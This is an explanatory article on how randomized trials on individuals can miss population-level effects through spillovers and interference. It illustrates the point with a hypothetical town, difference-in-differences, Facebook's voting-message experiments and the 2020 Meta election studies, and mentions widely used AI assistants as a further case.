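# Why experiments struggle to detect population-level harms from widely deployed AI

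## What a trial on individuals measures, and what an effect on a population is

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers choose at random who gets a treatment, then compare those people with the rest. These trials are the standard way to test drugs, and social scientists also use them to study technologies. For example, they pay some people to leave a social network for a few weeks, or give half of a company's staff an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, and compare them with people who carried on as before.

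A population-level harm is a loss to a society as a whole once a technology is in general use, such as a fall in average well-being. Most trials change the exposure of a few hundred or a few thousand people while everybody else keeps using the technology. If part of the harm reaches people through other people's use, both groups in the trial remain exposed to that part. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, formalizes this problem for the dispute about teenagers and social media, and names widespread access to generative AI as another case where it may matter.

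### Why chance makes a fair comparison

Suppose researchers want to know whether chatbots make people unhappier. They could survey users and non-users and compare the averages, but people may turn to chatbots because they are already unhappy, and then users would score lower even if chatbots had no effect. Adjusting for age, income or past illness helps only with the differences researchers thought to measure. Deciding by coin toss who uses a chatbot deals with the unmeasured differences too. The toss is unrelated to anyone's mood, age or history, so the two groups differ beforehand only by luck, and luck matters less as the groups grow. If the groups later differ by more than luck would explain, the chatbot is the remaining cause.

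Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes, a notation they associate with Donald Rubin. Yᵢ(1) is the score person i would have with the chatbot, and Yᵢ(0) is the score they would have without it. The chatbot's effect on that person is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because each person either uses the chatbot or does not. But researchers can estimate the average difference over a group, called the average treatment effect.

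Suppose four people would have happiness scores of 60, 64, 70 and 74 without a chatbot, and using it lowers each person's score by 1. If the two unhappiest people choose to use it, the users average 61 and the non-users 72, so a survey would show a gap of 11 points even though the true effect is 1. If the two users are instead picked at random, there are six equally likely pairs. Averaged across all six, users score 66 and non-users 67, so the expected gap equals the true effect of 1. A single draw can still give a badly wrong estimate, because one of the six pairs is the two unhappiest people. Real trials enrol hundreds of people to make such large errors less likely.

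A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. Randomization makes a trial's estimate correct, on average, for some estimand, but that may not be the estimand people are arguing about. Felton traces much of the disagreement over social media to differences between estimands that researchers don't state.

### When other people's exposure counts too

When we write Yᵢ(1) as a single number, as above, we assume that a person's score depends on their own use and not on anyone else's. This is called the no-interference assumption. Interference means that one person's outcome depends on whether other people are exposed, and a spillover is the effect of one person's exposure on someone else.

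Textbooks usually treat the assumption as part of a larger one, the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). SUTVA also requires that there be only one version of each treatment (*Estimating Causal Effects Under Interference Using Bayesian Generalized Propensity Scores*, 2018). "Using a chatbot" breaks that requirement, since it covers both five minutes of recipe questions and five hours of late-night conversation. This is a limited problem because, as Felton notes, the estimate becomes a weighted average of the effects of the different versions, with more weight on the more common ones. Interference is a more serious problem because Yᵢ(1) no longer has a single value and changes with what the neighbours do.

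Researchers also study spillovers outside technology. Fang and Forastiere (2025), in *Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects*, cite research on how cash payments to some households in Kenyan villages affect the living standards of the others, and on how insurance lessons for some Chinese rice farmers influence what their peers buy.

The fix is to let each person's outcome depend on the whole list of who is treated. This list, written **Z**, is a string of ones and zeros with one entry per member of the population. Each person then has eight potential outcomes instead of two in a population of three, and 2 to the power of 10,000, a number more than 3,000 digits long, in a town of 10,000. Imbens (2024) notes in *Interference and Complex Experiments* that if everyone's treatment can affect everyone else in any way, researchers can learn little,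 so they must assume some limit on who affects whom.

Two comparisons from this set matter here. Felton's treatment is encouragement to quit, so 1 marks a person whom researchers encourage and 0 marks a person they don't. The subscript −i means everyone except person i.

Individual effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Yᵢ(Zᵢ = 1, **Z**₋ᵢ = **0**) − Yᵢ(Zᵢ = 0, **Z**₋ᵢ = **0**) ]

Population effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Yᵢ(**Z** = **1**) − Yᵢ(**Z** = **0**) ]

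The individual effect is the change in a person's outcome when only that person's exposure changes, averaged over the n members of the population. Felton calls this the average local-intervention effect. The population effect is the change in the average outcome when everyone's exposure changes together, which Felton calls the average global-intervention effect. Both expressions subtract the outcome in a world where nobody quits, but the individual effect subtracts it from the outcome when one person quits alone, and the population effect from the outcome when everyone quits.

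Imbens takes the same comparison, between treating everyone and treating no one, as the main quantity of interest under interference. Other writers call it the global average treatment effect. Fang and Forastiere note that it equals the ordinary average treatment effect when there is no interference. In that case, a trial on individuals also measures the population effect.

### No interference in the trial, interference in the town

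Researchers can miss the problem even if they check whether the people in their trial influence one another. Felton shows that the no-interference assumption has two versions, one about the participants and one about the population they come from, and that the first can hold while the second fails.

Suppose researchers recruit one resident from each of 500 unconnected towns. The participants never meet, so whether one of them quits doesn't affect the others, and there is no interference among them. The trial's statistics can be faultless, yet every participant still lives in a town full of users and is exposed to whatever effects those users have on the people around them. Felton compares this to a cramped, badly ventilated apartment building full of heavy smokers, where a resident who quits alone keeps breathing everyone else's smoke.

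In many trials, participants may know each other, as students at one university might, and one participant's assignment can then affect another's score. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens, 2017) defines an expected average treatment effect for this case. It is the effect of switching one person's assignment while holding the others fixed, averaged over all the assignments that the randomization could have produced. According to Felton, individually randomized trials (those that assign single people) can still identify this quantity so long as interference among the participants is limited. But it is still the effect of changing one person's assignment at a time, so the trial does not measure the effect on a society, even when participants know each other.

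### A town of 10,000 users

A made-up town shows how far apart the two effects can be. It has 10,000 residents, and each would score 70 on a well-being scale if nobody used a certain technology. Using it costs the user 1 point. Other people's use costs everyone, users and abstainers alike, 4 points times the share of the town that uses it. For any resident,

score = 70 − (1 if the resident uses it) − 4 × (share of the town that uses it).

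When everybody uses it, everybody scores 70 − 1 − 4 = 65. The town has lost 5 points per person.

Researchers now recruit 100 residents and choose 50 of them at random to quit. The share of users in the town falls from 100% to 99.5%, which raises everyone's score by 0.02 points. The quitters score 66.02 and the other 50 participants, the control group, score 65.02, a difference of 1 point. The quitters no longer suffer the harm from their own use, but both groups still suffer almost all the harm from their neighbours' use. The 0.02-point gain also reaches both groups equally, so it cancels when the researchers subtract one average from the other.

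Enrolling more of the town does not help. The table gives the scores at different levels of use. Where a group is empty, the figure is what a single person in it would score.

| Share of the town using it | Score of a user | Score of a non-user | Difference | Town average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65 | 66 | 1 | 65 |
| 99.5% | 65.02 | 66.02 | 1 | 65.025 |
| 50% | 67 | 68 | 1 | 67.5 |
| 0% | 69 | 70 | 1 | 70 |

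Even if researchers assigned every resident by coin toss and half the town quit, the two halves would still differ by only 1 point, while the town average would have risen by 2.5. Comparing the halves misses the part of the rise that they share. To measure it, researchers need another town where nobody quit. Cluster-randomized trials apply this idea by randomly assigning whole groups instead of individuals.

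A bigger sample does not help either. Suppose scores vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 points, and researchers recruit a few people from each of many towns like this one. With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval typically runs from about −1 to 3. This is a null result, because the estimate cannot be distinguished from zero. With 20,000 in each group, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2. The second trial is ten times as precise, but it estimates an effect of 1 point, while the population effect is 5. A larger sample reduces sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but it does not reduce the 4-point gap between the two effects.

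With different numbers, using the technology might raise the user's score by 1 point, while others' use lowers everyone's score by 3 points times the share who use it. At full use everybody scores 70 + 1 − 3 = 68, which is 2 points lower than without the technology. A resident who quits alone drops to 67. A trial that takes the technology away from a few users would therefore show a 1-point benefit from using it, and a larger trial would make that benefit look more certain. The estimate is a sound guide for one resident deciding alone, because using the technology raises that resident's score whatever the neighbours do. But it has the wrong sign for a town council considering a ban, which would raise everyone's score by 2 points.

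### Which way the gap runs

In both versions of the town, the population did worse than the trial suggested, but a population can also do better. If a technology has a private effect b and a spillover g at full use, the trial measures b, while the effect on the population is b + g. The trial therefore makes the technology look better than it is when g is harmful and worse than it is when g is beneficial. Vaccination has a beneficial spillover because vaccinated people are less likely to infect others, so a comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same town leaves out some of the vaccine's benefit.

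The town is also simpler than most real cases because its spillover rises linearly with adoption and the harm to each user stays constant. A local newspaper may survive losing a tenth of its readers but close if it loses half. A messaging app becomes more useful as more of a person's friends join, so its effect on each user depends on how many others have it. Two trials of the same app, run five years apart, could therefore give different results and both be correct.

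Spillovers can also travel through markets, between people who never meet. A general-equilibrium effect is the part of a population effect that arises because prices, hiring, competition or institutions adjust to widespread use. In *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998) simulated a $500 increase in college tuition subsidies in a model of the US economy of the mid-1980s. With wages held fixed, as a small study implicitly assumes, college attendance rose by 5.3%. When wages could adjust, it rose by 0.46%, so the small-scale estimate was more than ten times too large. A national subsidy produces more graduates, which reduces the wage advantage of a degree, and students who foresee this have less reason to enrol. The subsidy also affects people who would never have gone to college. They earn more because their kind of labour becomes scarcer, but they also pay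 higher taxes. These results come from a model and depend on what students expect. When the simulated students were short-sighted, the short-run rise in enrolment was much closer to 5.3%.

### Comparing changes between groups

When a technology or policy arrives in some places but not others, researchers can study it without a trial. The most common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which some states expanded in 2014 and others did not. The example uses deaths per 100,000 adults aged 20 to 64, weighted by population.

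| | 2013 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that expanded Medicaid | 322.7 | 326.5 | +3.7 |
| States that did not | 376.4 | 382.7 | +6.3 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −2.6 |

(The 0.1 discrepancy in the top row is due to rounding.) The death rate in the expanding states rose by 3.7 per 100,000, which on its own would suggest that insurance increased deaths. In 2014, the expanding states had 56 fewer deaths per 100,000 than the other states, but most of that gap already existed the year before. Difference-in-differences removes both the earlier gap and the upward trend the two groups shared, leaving a reduction of 2.6. Baker and colleagues offer this as a teaching example, and with a standard error of 1.5 the estimate is barely distinguishable from chance. The result also depends on the estimand. Weighting every county equally, whatever its population, gives an increase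 of 0.1, because the calculation then estimates the effect for the average county rather than the average adult.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the expansion, death rates in the two groups of states would have changed by the same amount. In a trial, random assignment makes the groups comparable, but here researchers have to argue that they are. No data can settle the question, because nobody observes what would have happened in the expanding states without the expansion. The calculation also assumes no interference, so Medicaid in one county must not affect deaths in the next.

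Difference-in-differences can recover a population effect, but only if the groups are large enough to contain the spillovers. In the earlier version of the town, the technology takes 1 point off its user, and other people's use takes off up to 4 more. If everyone there adopts it in a year when a hard winter also lowers everybody by a point, the town falls from 70 to 64. A second town, without the technology, falls from 72 to 71. The difference between the changes of −6 and −1 is −5, the full population effect. If instead half of the first town adopts it and researchers compare users with non-users inside that town, users fall from 70 to 66 and non-users from 70 to 67. The difference is then −1, the same as in the trial.

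Spillovers between the towns also distort the comparison. If the second town has no users but still loses 2 points through its dealings with the first, it falls from 72 to 69 instead of 71, and the estimate shrinks from −5 to −3. The harm looks smaller because the comparison group has suffered some of it. In their tuition example, Heckman and colleagues likewise object to using people who would not change their schooling as the benchmark, because the policy changes those people's wages too, so their wages do not show what would have happened without it.

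*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares the output of academics who write with AI assistance with that of academics who do not. The two groups often collaborate, so one group's use of AI could affect the other's output. One check drops comparison authors who had links to future AI-assisted writers before those writers took up the tools. The estimated productivity gains are then about 20% in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 81% in 2025. A stricter check drops every comparison author with such a link at any time, and the estimates rise slightly, to 25%, 51% and 88%. Spillovers between collaborators therefore do not seem to explain the result. Competition is harder to rule out with these checks. Journals have limited space, and if AI-assisted papers crowd out other papers, the authors who lose out may have no link to anyone who uses AI. They would remain in the comparison group,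 and their losses would add to the measured gain.

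## Facebook's 2010 voting message: effects that reached users' friends

The formula for the made-up town specified the spillover, but in a real population researchers have to estimate it. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) estimated the spillover from a message that Facebook showed its US users on 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections. This spillover raised turnout, which few people would call a harm, but a harmful spillover between friends would raise the same measurement problems.

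### The message and the voting records

The experiment included every US user aged 18 or over who opened Facebook that day. Each user was randomly assigned to one of three groups.

| Group | Users | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Social message | 60,055,176 | A reminder to vote, a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had |
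| Informational message | 611,044 | The same, without the friends |
| Control | 613,096 | No message |

The split is lopsided because Facebook wanted to encourage as many people as possible to vote, according to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*.

To test whether the message raised turnout, the researchers used public voting records from 13 states. In the United States, these records show whether a person voted, though not for whom. The researchers could not rely on clicks on the button, because the control group had no button and some people may click it to look good in front of their friends.

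Facebook did not want anyone to link a named user to a voting record, so the researchers matched users to records in groups, a method described in *Yahtzee* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2013). They turned the name and birth date of each person in the voting records into a code, used the codes to sort people into groups of five, and gave Facebook only the number in each group who had voted. Facebook sorted its own users by the same codes and gave each user the count for their group. Facebook could infer little about a person from one count, but the team repeated the sorting dozens of times with new groups, and a voter's groups contain more voters on average than an abstainer's. The method matched 6,338,882 users and classified about 95% of voters and abstainers correctly. If the classification errors were unrelated to the message, they make its effect look slightly smaller than it was.

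Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher in the social-message group than in the control group (standard error 0.17). The informational message had an estimated effect of 0.00 points (standard error 0.28), so showing friends' faces seems to have mattered.

The uncertainty is large for an experiment on 61 million people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points. Only about 1% of the matched users, some 60,000, were in the control group, and the size of the smaller group limits how precise the comparison can be.

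### How the friend effect was estimated

Friends tend to resemble each other, so two friends may both vote without either having influenced the other. Random assignment avoids this problem because chance alone determined whether a user's friend saw the message.

Bond and colleagues ranked friendships by how often the two people interacted on Facebook, for example through comments, messages and photo tags, and called the top 20% "close". A survey had confirmed that the pairs who interacted most were the most likely to be close friends in real life. The average user had about 10 close friends and 139 others.

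Next, they compared the close friends of people who saw the social message with the close friends of people in the control group. Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, write the comparison as a formula. Let Gᵢⱼ be 1 if persons i and j are close friends, Zⱼ be 1 if j saw the message, and Yᵢ be 1 if i voted. Summing over all pairs,

friend effect = [ Σ Gᵢⱼ Zⱼ Yᵢ / Σ Gᵢⱼ Zⱼ ] − [ Σ Gᵢⱼ (1 − Zⱼ) Yᵢ / Σ Gᵢⱼ (1 − Zⱼ) ]

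The effect on friends was calculated as the turnout of people whose friend saw the message minus the turnout of people whose friend did not. Each friendship was counted separately, so someone with ten close friends was counted ten times. The difference was 0.224 percentage points per close friend.

To see whether chance could produce a difference of 0.224, the researchers kept the network and everyone's votes fixed, repeatedly reshuffled who had seen the message, and recalculated the difference each time. It fell between −0.181 and 0.174 in 95% of the shuffles, so 0.224 would be unusual if friends had no influence.

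The last step was to turn percentage points into votes. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, set out the arithmetic:

1. About 6.2 million matched users saw the social message. An increase of 0.39 points among them is about 24,000 votes.
2. The 13 states hold about 40% of the country's registered voters. Dividing by 0.40 gives about 60,000 votes nationally.
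3. Bond and colleagues put the combined effect of a user's close friends at 1.8 points, which at 0.224 points each corresponds to about eight friends rather than ten. The same calculation then gives about 280,000 votes.

Together these make 340,000 votes, or 0.14% of the voting-age population. The researchers counted no votes from users they could not match to a voting record, although the message presumably led some of them to vote too. National Geographic applied the 0.39 points to all 61 million users, which gives 238,000 direct votes instead of 60,000.

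### Why the plain comparison misses most of the votes

Suppose turnout would have been 50% without any message. By the published estimates, a user who sees the social message votes with probability 50 + 0.39 + 1.8 = 52.19%. A control user doesn't see it, but nearly all of that user's close friends do, so the probability is 50 + 1.8 = 51.8%. The difference is only 0.39 points because the friends' effect adds 1.8 points in both groups and cancels, as the neighbours' effect did in the made-up town.

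As in the town, treating only half the users would have left this difference unchanged. The population effect is about 2.2 points. *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (Eckles, Karrer and Ugander, 2014) treats this effect as what the voting study aimed to measure. James Fowler, who led the team, told National Geographic that if they had looked only at the direct effect, they "would have missed the whole story".

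Aronow, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*, simulated a network of 400 people to measure the error from ignoring spillovers when estimating the effect of treating everyone. When spillovers reinforced the treatment, the true effect was 58, but the estimate averaged 35. When spillovers worked against the treatment, the true effect was 15, but the estimate averaged 29.

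No user experienced anything close to a world without the message. For someone with ten close friends, the chance that none of them saw the social message was 0.02 to the power of 10, which is effectively zero. The estimated friend effect therefore comes mostly from comparing people who had all their close friends treated with people who had all but one treated. To reach 280,000 votes, the researchers had to assume that every other friend added the same amount. The true total is higher if the first reminder from a friend has most of the effect and the tenth adds little, and lower if reminders work only when they come from nearly all of a person's friends.

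### Doubts about the friend effect

The figure of 280,000 votes through friends is very uncertain. The combined effect was estimated at 1.8 points, and 95% of the shuffles gave effects between −1.3 and 1.2 points. If that estimate is uncertain by about the same amount, the number of votes through friends could be between about 85,000 and 475,000. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told National Geographic that effects this small sounded like zero to him, and that people who look for significance among small effects can find all sorts of things that might not replicate.

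Athey and colleagues found a flaw in the shuffling. Reassigning the message while holding everyone's vote fixed is valid only if the message changed nobody's vote, including the votes of people who saw it. But Bond and colleagues had just reported that it did change those people's votes. The published p-values are therefore not generally valid. In simple cases, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time can give them 20% of the time. The distortion was probably much smaller here, because it depends on the size of the direct effect, which was tiny compared with the ordinary variation in who votes.

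The definition of a close friend matters more. Bond and colleagues say they chose the 80% cutoff arbitrarily. When they split friendships into ten equal bands by interaction, the effect on voting was distinguishable from chance only in the top two, the same two that the cutoff selects. They had expected closer friends to have more influence, but that expectation doesn't determine where the cutoff should be, and a cutoff chosen to fit the results would exaggerate the effect.

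The researchers found no evidence that the other 139 friends affected voting. But an effect of 0.01 points from each friend would be far too small to detect in data this noisy. Together, those effects would add 1.4 points per user, nearly as much as all the close friends combined.

The friendship list is also an imperfect guide to who influences whom. Taylor and Eckles (2017) point out in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* that most people have online friends they never meet and real-life friends they aren't connected to online. In the simulations by Aronow and colleagues, missing ties biased the estimates because some people who seemed to have no treated friends did have them.

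### The 2012 repetition

Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and separated two parts of the message, a banner at the top of the page and news feed stories about friends who had voted. Again, only 1% of users got neither. The researchers matched 15.1 million users in the same 13 states to voting records.

Turnout was 74.08% among people who got both the banner and the feed stories and 73.91% among those who got neither. The 0.17-point difference could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.4). Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 raised it to 0.24 points and narrowed the interval to 0.03 to 0.44. The friend analysis now allowed for each person's own treatment, which Aronow and colleagues regard as a correction of the earlier method. Each close friend who got the banner added 0.10 points to turnout, which was outside the range that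 held 99% of the shuffles. The feed stories had no detectable effect on friends.

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect (percentage points) | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Definition of a close friend | Top 20% by interaction | Top 10% by interaction |
| Average number of close friends | About 10 | About 5 |
| Effect per treated close friend (points) | 0.224 | 0.10 |
| Direct votes | 60,000 | 90,000 |
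| Votes through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |
| Total divided by direct votes | 5.7 | 3 |

The direct effects are not quite comparable because the 2012 figure includes people who never logged in that day. Adjusting for this raises that figure to about 0.35.

The 2012 repetition makes it more likely that the friend effect is real, though much the same team ran it on the same platform. It gives less support to the size of the effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2010 figures as an example of an effect on society more than five times the effect on individuals. In the 2012 figures it is three times as large, but that experiment used a stricter definition of friendship, and the estimates for both years are very uncertain. In either year, a researcher who measured only the direct effect would have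 missed most of the estimated votes.

### Hate posts on X in Nigeria

Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, looked for spillovers among 73,136 Nigerian users of X who had posted, shared or liked ethnic hate. For 20 weeks the researchers paid X to show half of these users short videos in which Nigerian celebrities spoke against such hate. They avoided Facebook's problem of having almost everyone treated. They sorted users into 4,253 clusters by who mentioned whom, randomly assigned whole clusters to see the videos or not, and then switched each person's assignment with 18% probability. As a result, some users had mostly treated contacts and others had mostly untreated ones.

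Hate posts fell by 2.5% in the treatment group, or by an estimated 5.5% among the 46% of that group who received an ad. The researchers found no spillover between participants, but they had little chance of finding any, since only 3.4% of the accounts that participants reposted belonged to other participants.

They then examined 400 accounts outside the trial that had relied on participants for at least 37% of their reposts. For each additional percentage point of an account's audience in the treatment group, participants reposted its hate content 2.9% less. Part of that drop is the direct effect, because treated people repost less hate. Reposts by people outside the trial are better evidence of a spillover. They fell by 2.1% per point, but the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.075). The number of outsiders who stopped reposting an account's hate content gave a clearer result (p = 0.025).

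Scaling their result to the audience shares that were actually treated, Jahani and colleagues estimate that hate reposts of these accounts fell by about 53%. This is hard to reconcile with the direct effect. Treated participants cut their hate reposts by 2.6%, so moving 1% of an audience into the treatment group should remove about 0.03% of its hate reposts, roughly a hundredth of the estimate. Jahani and colleagues suggest that X's ranking system shows a post to fewer people when it gets less engagement. That could multiply a small change, but they did not observe the ranking system, and 400 accounts is a small sample for such a large claim.

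### What the provider of an AI assistant would need

Bond and colleagues could estimate the effect on users' friends because Facebook knew who was friends with whom, state governments recorded who voted, and the researchers could match more than six million users to the voting records. Even with all this data, the estimated effect was barely statistically significant.

The company behind a popular AI assistant has enough users for an experiment like Facebook's and can randomize what they see, but it usually doesn't know how they are connected to other people. An account contains a person's conversations with the assistant, not a list of the people that person lives with, works with or advises. Business accounts partly fill this gap by showing who a user's colleagues are, and a company that also runs a social network could combine its data with the assistant's. However, Taylor and Eckles stress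 that the network has to be the one through which the behaviour spreads. If a user's long evenings with a chatbot affect a spouse who has no account, neither source would show it.

The provider also lacks data on the outcomes. Official records cover voting, deaths and employment, and a provider could in principle match its users to some of them, but it would need names and birth dates, as Facebook did. There is no register of loneliness or trust in other people, so researchers would have to run surveys, which reach far fewer people than a voter file. Even a perfect list of friends would help little with harms that spread through markets, because a job applicant who loses out to someone with an AI-written cover letter has probably never met that person.

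## The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The 2010 experiment changed what almost every American on Facebook saw on a single day. In five experiments around the 2020 presidential election, researchers instead changed Facebook or Instagram for several thousand people at a time, over weeks or months, and left both platforms as they were for everyone else. None of the five detectably changed how polarized the participants were.

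### Who ran the experiments

The experiments were part of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, a collaboration between Meta, which owns both platforms, and 17 outside academics. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose the other 15.

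Critics have questioned how independent the academics were from Meta. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports that the academics had the final say on the analysis plan and the text, registered the plan before they had the data, and took no money from Meta for the project. Meta paid the research costs but could not block a result. Several academics on the project had received grants, fees or consulting work from the company at other times.

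Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's outside observer, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but, as Iyer reports, thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence. In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner added that Meta would not consider ideas that required new engineering to change how Facebook worked.

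### Three changes to the feed

Facebook's algorithm ranks the posts available to each user and shows the highest-scoring ones first. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced this ranking with a chronological feed, newest posts first, for a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. The change lasted from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

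Participants with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of posts from sources the company had designated untrustworthy rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half. Polarization, knowledge of the election and turnout did not detectably change.

In a second experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, removed every reshared post from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. They recruited from 193,880 users who had agreed to take part in research, 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. Removing reshares cut the share of political news in the treated feeds by more than half and the amount of content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram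 Research Election Study*. Treated participants knew less about recent news but were no less polarized.

The third experiment tested whether people become more extreme when they mostly hear from their own side. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. Facebook's software classed each participant as liberal or conservative, and for half of them it ranked posts from friends, groups and pages with the same leaning lower. Like-minded sources then supplied 36.2% of what the treated participants saw, or 92 posts on a typical day, compared with 53.7%, or 143 posts, in the control group. The share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because politically mixed sources made up most of the difference.

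Nyhan and colleagues then measured eight political attitudes, including affective polarization, the gap between a person's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one. None of the eight changed detectably. Seven of the estimates lay within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight. An effect of 0.12 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. They also tested subgroups, such as people with strong ideological views or little political knowledge, and found no significant effect in any of 272 comparisons.

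Nyhan and colleagues offer several explanations. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw, so even a large change to the feed only slightly changes the political information a person gets overall. Few people change their minds during a bitter presidential campaign. The researchers also reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, for ethical reasons, and an increase might have a larger effect.

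### Removing political ads

The most recent of the five results is from *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, for which Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the election, Meta replaced every political ad in some participants' feeds with a non-political one. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week, though half saw about nine or fewer. For another group of Facebook users, Meta removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters.

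None of the outcomes changed detectably. The 95% confidence intervals rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on political knowledge, polarization, participation and belief that the election was fair.

The intervals still include effects as large as 30 net votes per $1,000 of presidential advertising, compared with about six in an earlier study of television advertising. Allcott and colleagues therefore accept that the ads may have been worth buying, even though their effect on the average user was too small to detect.

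### Paying people to leave

The deactivation experiment changed participants' lives the most. Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to stay off for one week, so that both groups experienced deactivation. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five more weeks without the platform.

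About 15% to 20% of the deactivation group still logged in on a given day, and the researchers adjusted their estimates to show the effect of staying away completely. The table gives these effects in standard deviations, and any ranges shown are 95% confidence intervals. A negative number means leaving the platform reduced the outcome.

| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
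| Affective polarization | −0.031 (−0.062 to just under 0) | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) |
| Issue polarization (opinions in line with one's party) | Within ±0.04 | Within ±0.04 |
| Belief that the election was legitimate | Within ±0.04 | Within ±0.04 |
| Political knowledge | −0.033 (−0.069 to 0.003) | −0.028 to 0.050 |
| Favourable view of Donald Trump | −0.013 (−0.030 to 0.005) | −0.014 to 0.021 |
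| Political participation | −0.167 | −0.090 |

Leaving the platforms clearly reduced participation, mainly in online activities such as posting about politics and signing petitions, which are hard to do on a platform one has left. Turnout did not change detectably, and the intervals rule out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

The small effect on knowledge combines two opposing changes. People who left Facebook became worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 standard deviations. They may also have become better at spotting false stories in circulation, by 0.042 standard deviations, but that estimate did not meet the researchers' significance threshold after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

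Leaving Facebook may also have reduced votes for Trump. The estimate corresponds to 1.16 percentage points of the two-party vote among participants, which Allcott and colleagues call large enough to matter in a close election. But it narrowly missed the same threshold for statistical significance, and participants' ratings of Trump barely changed, which makes an effect of that size less plausible.

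Whether the polarization estimates are "close to zero" depends on the comparison. Allcott and colleagues cite research estimating that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. An effect of 0.031 equals about a year and a half of that growth, and the far end of the interval, 0.062, equals about three years. Either would be a large effect for five weeks off the platform, but small compared with four decades of growth. An earlier experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, found that leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization by 0.10 standard deviations, which the 2020 intervals exclude. The researchers suggest that one platform matters less in a presidential year because people hear so much about politics elsewhere.

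### What stayed the same around the participants

About 231 million people in the United States used Facebook each month in late 2020. The roughly 5,400 who left it for six weeks were one in 43,000 of those users. A participant with 150 friends would almost certainly have had no friend who also left for the experiment. Both groups in each experiment therefore lived in the same country, where almost everyone else still used Facebook as usual.

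Friends' posts are the most direct example. Participants with a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through ranked feeds and shared. Iyer lists this among the limitations the researchers acknowledged. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make a similar point about the like-minded experiment, in which the software could reorder only the posts that a participant's connections had shared. Those connections had chosen what to share while using the normal algorithm.

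News outlets also kept operating as before. Suppose the ranked feed places angry headlines higher and editors respond by writing more of them. People who have never had a Facebook account will see the same headlines on the outlets' own sites or hear them from friends. In the deactivation experiment, the control group reported getting political information from various sources about 26 times a week, and leaving Facebook or Instagram reduced that by only about one time a week. If Facebook had influenced what the other sources covered, people who left it were still exposed to most of that influence.

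Campaigns kept raising and spending money during the experiment. In the Facebook control group, 46% of the presidential ads people saw asked for donations. Campaigns can spend those donations on television ads or door-to-door canvassing, which reach voters regardless of what is in their feeds. Removing the ads from a few thousand feeds had almost no effect on either campaign's budget. If Meta had removed them from every feed, the campaigns would have lost some donations, saved the money they had planned to spend on the ads, and changed their plans.

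The researchers knew about this limit. Allcott and colleagues warn that eliminating either platform could have "general equilibrium" effects on "how people get information and what media outlets cover". In another paper from the collaboration, the researchers write that their design "cannot speak to 'general equilibrium' effects", because that would mean drawing conclusions about society. The political scientist Kevin Munger quotes that line in a critical essay, *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, and asks what such studies are for if they cannot support those conclusions.

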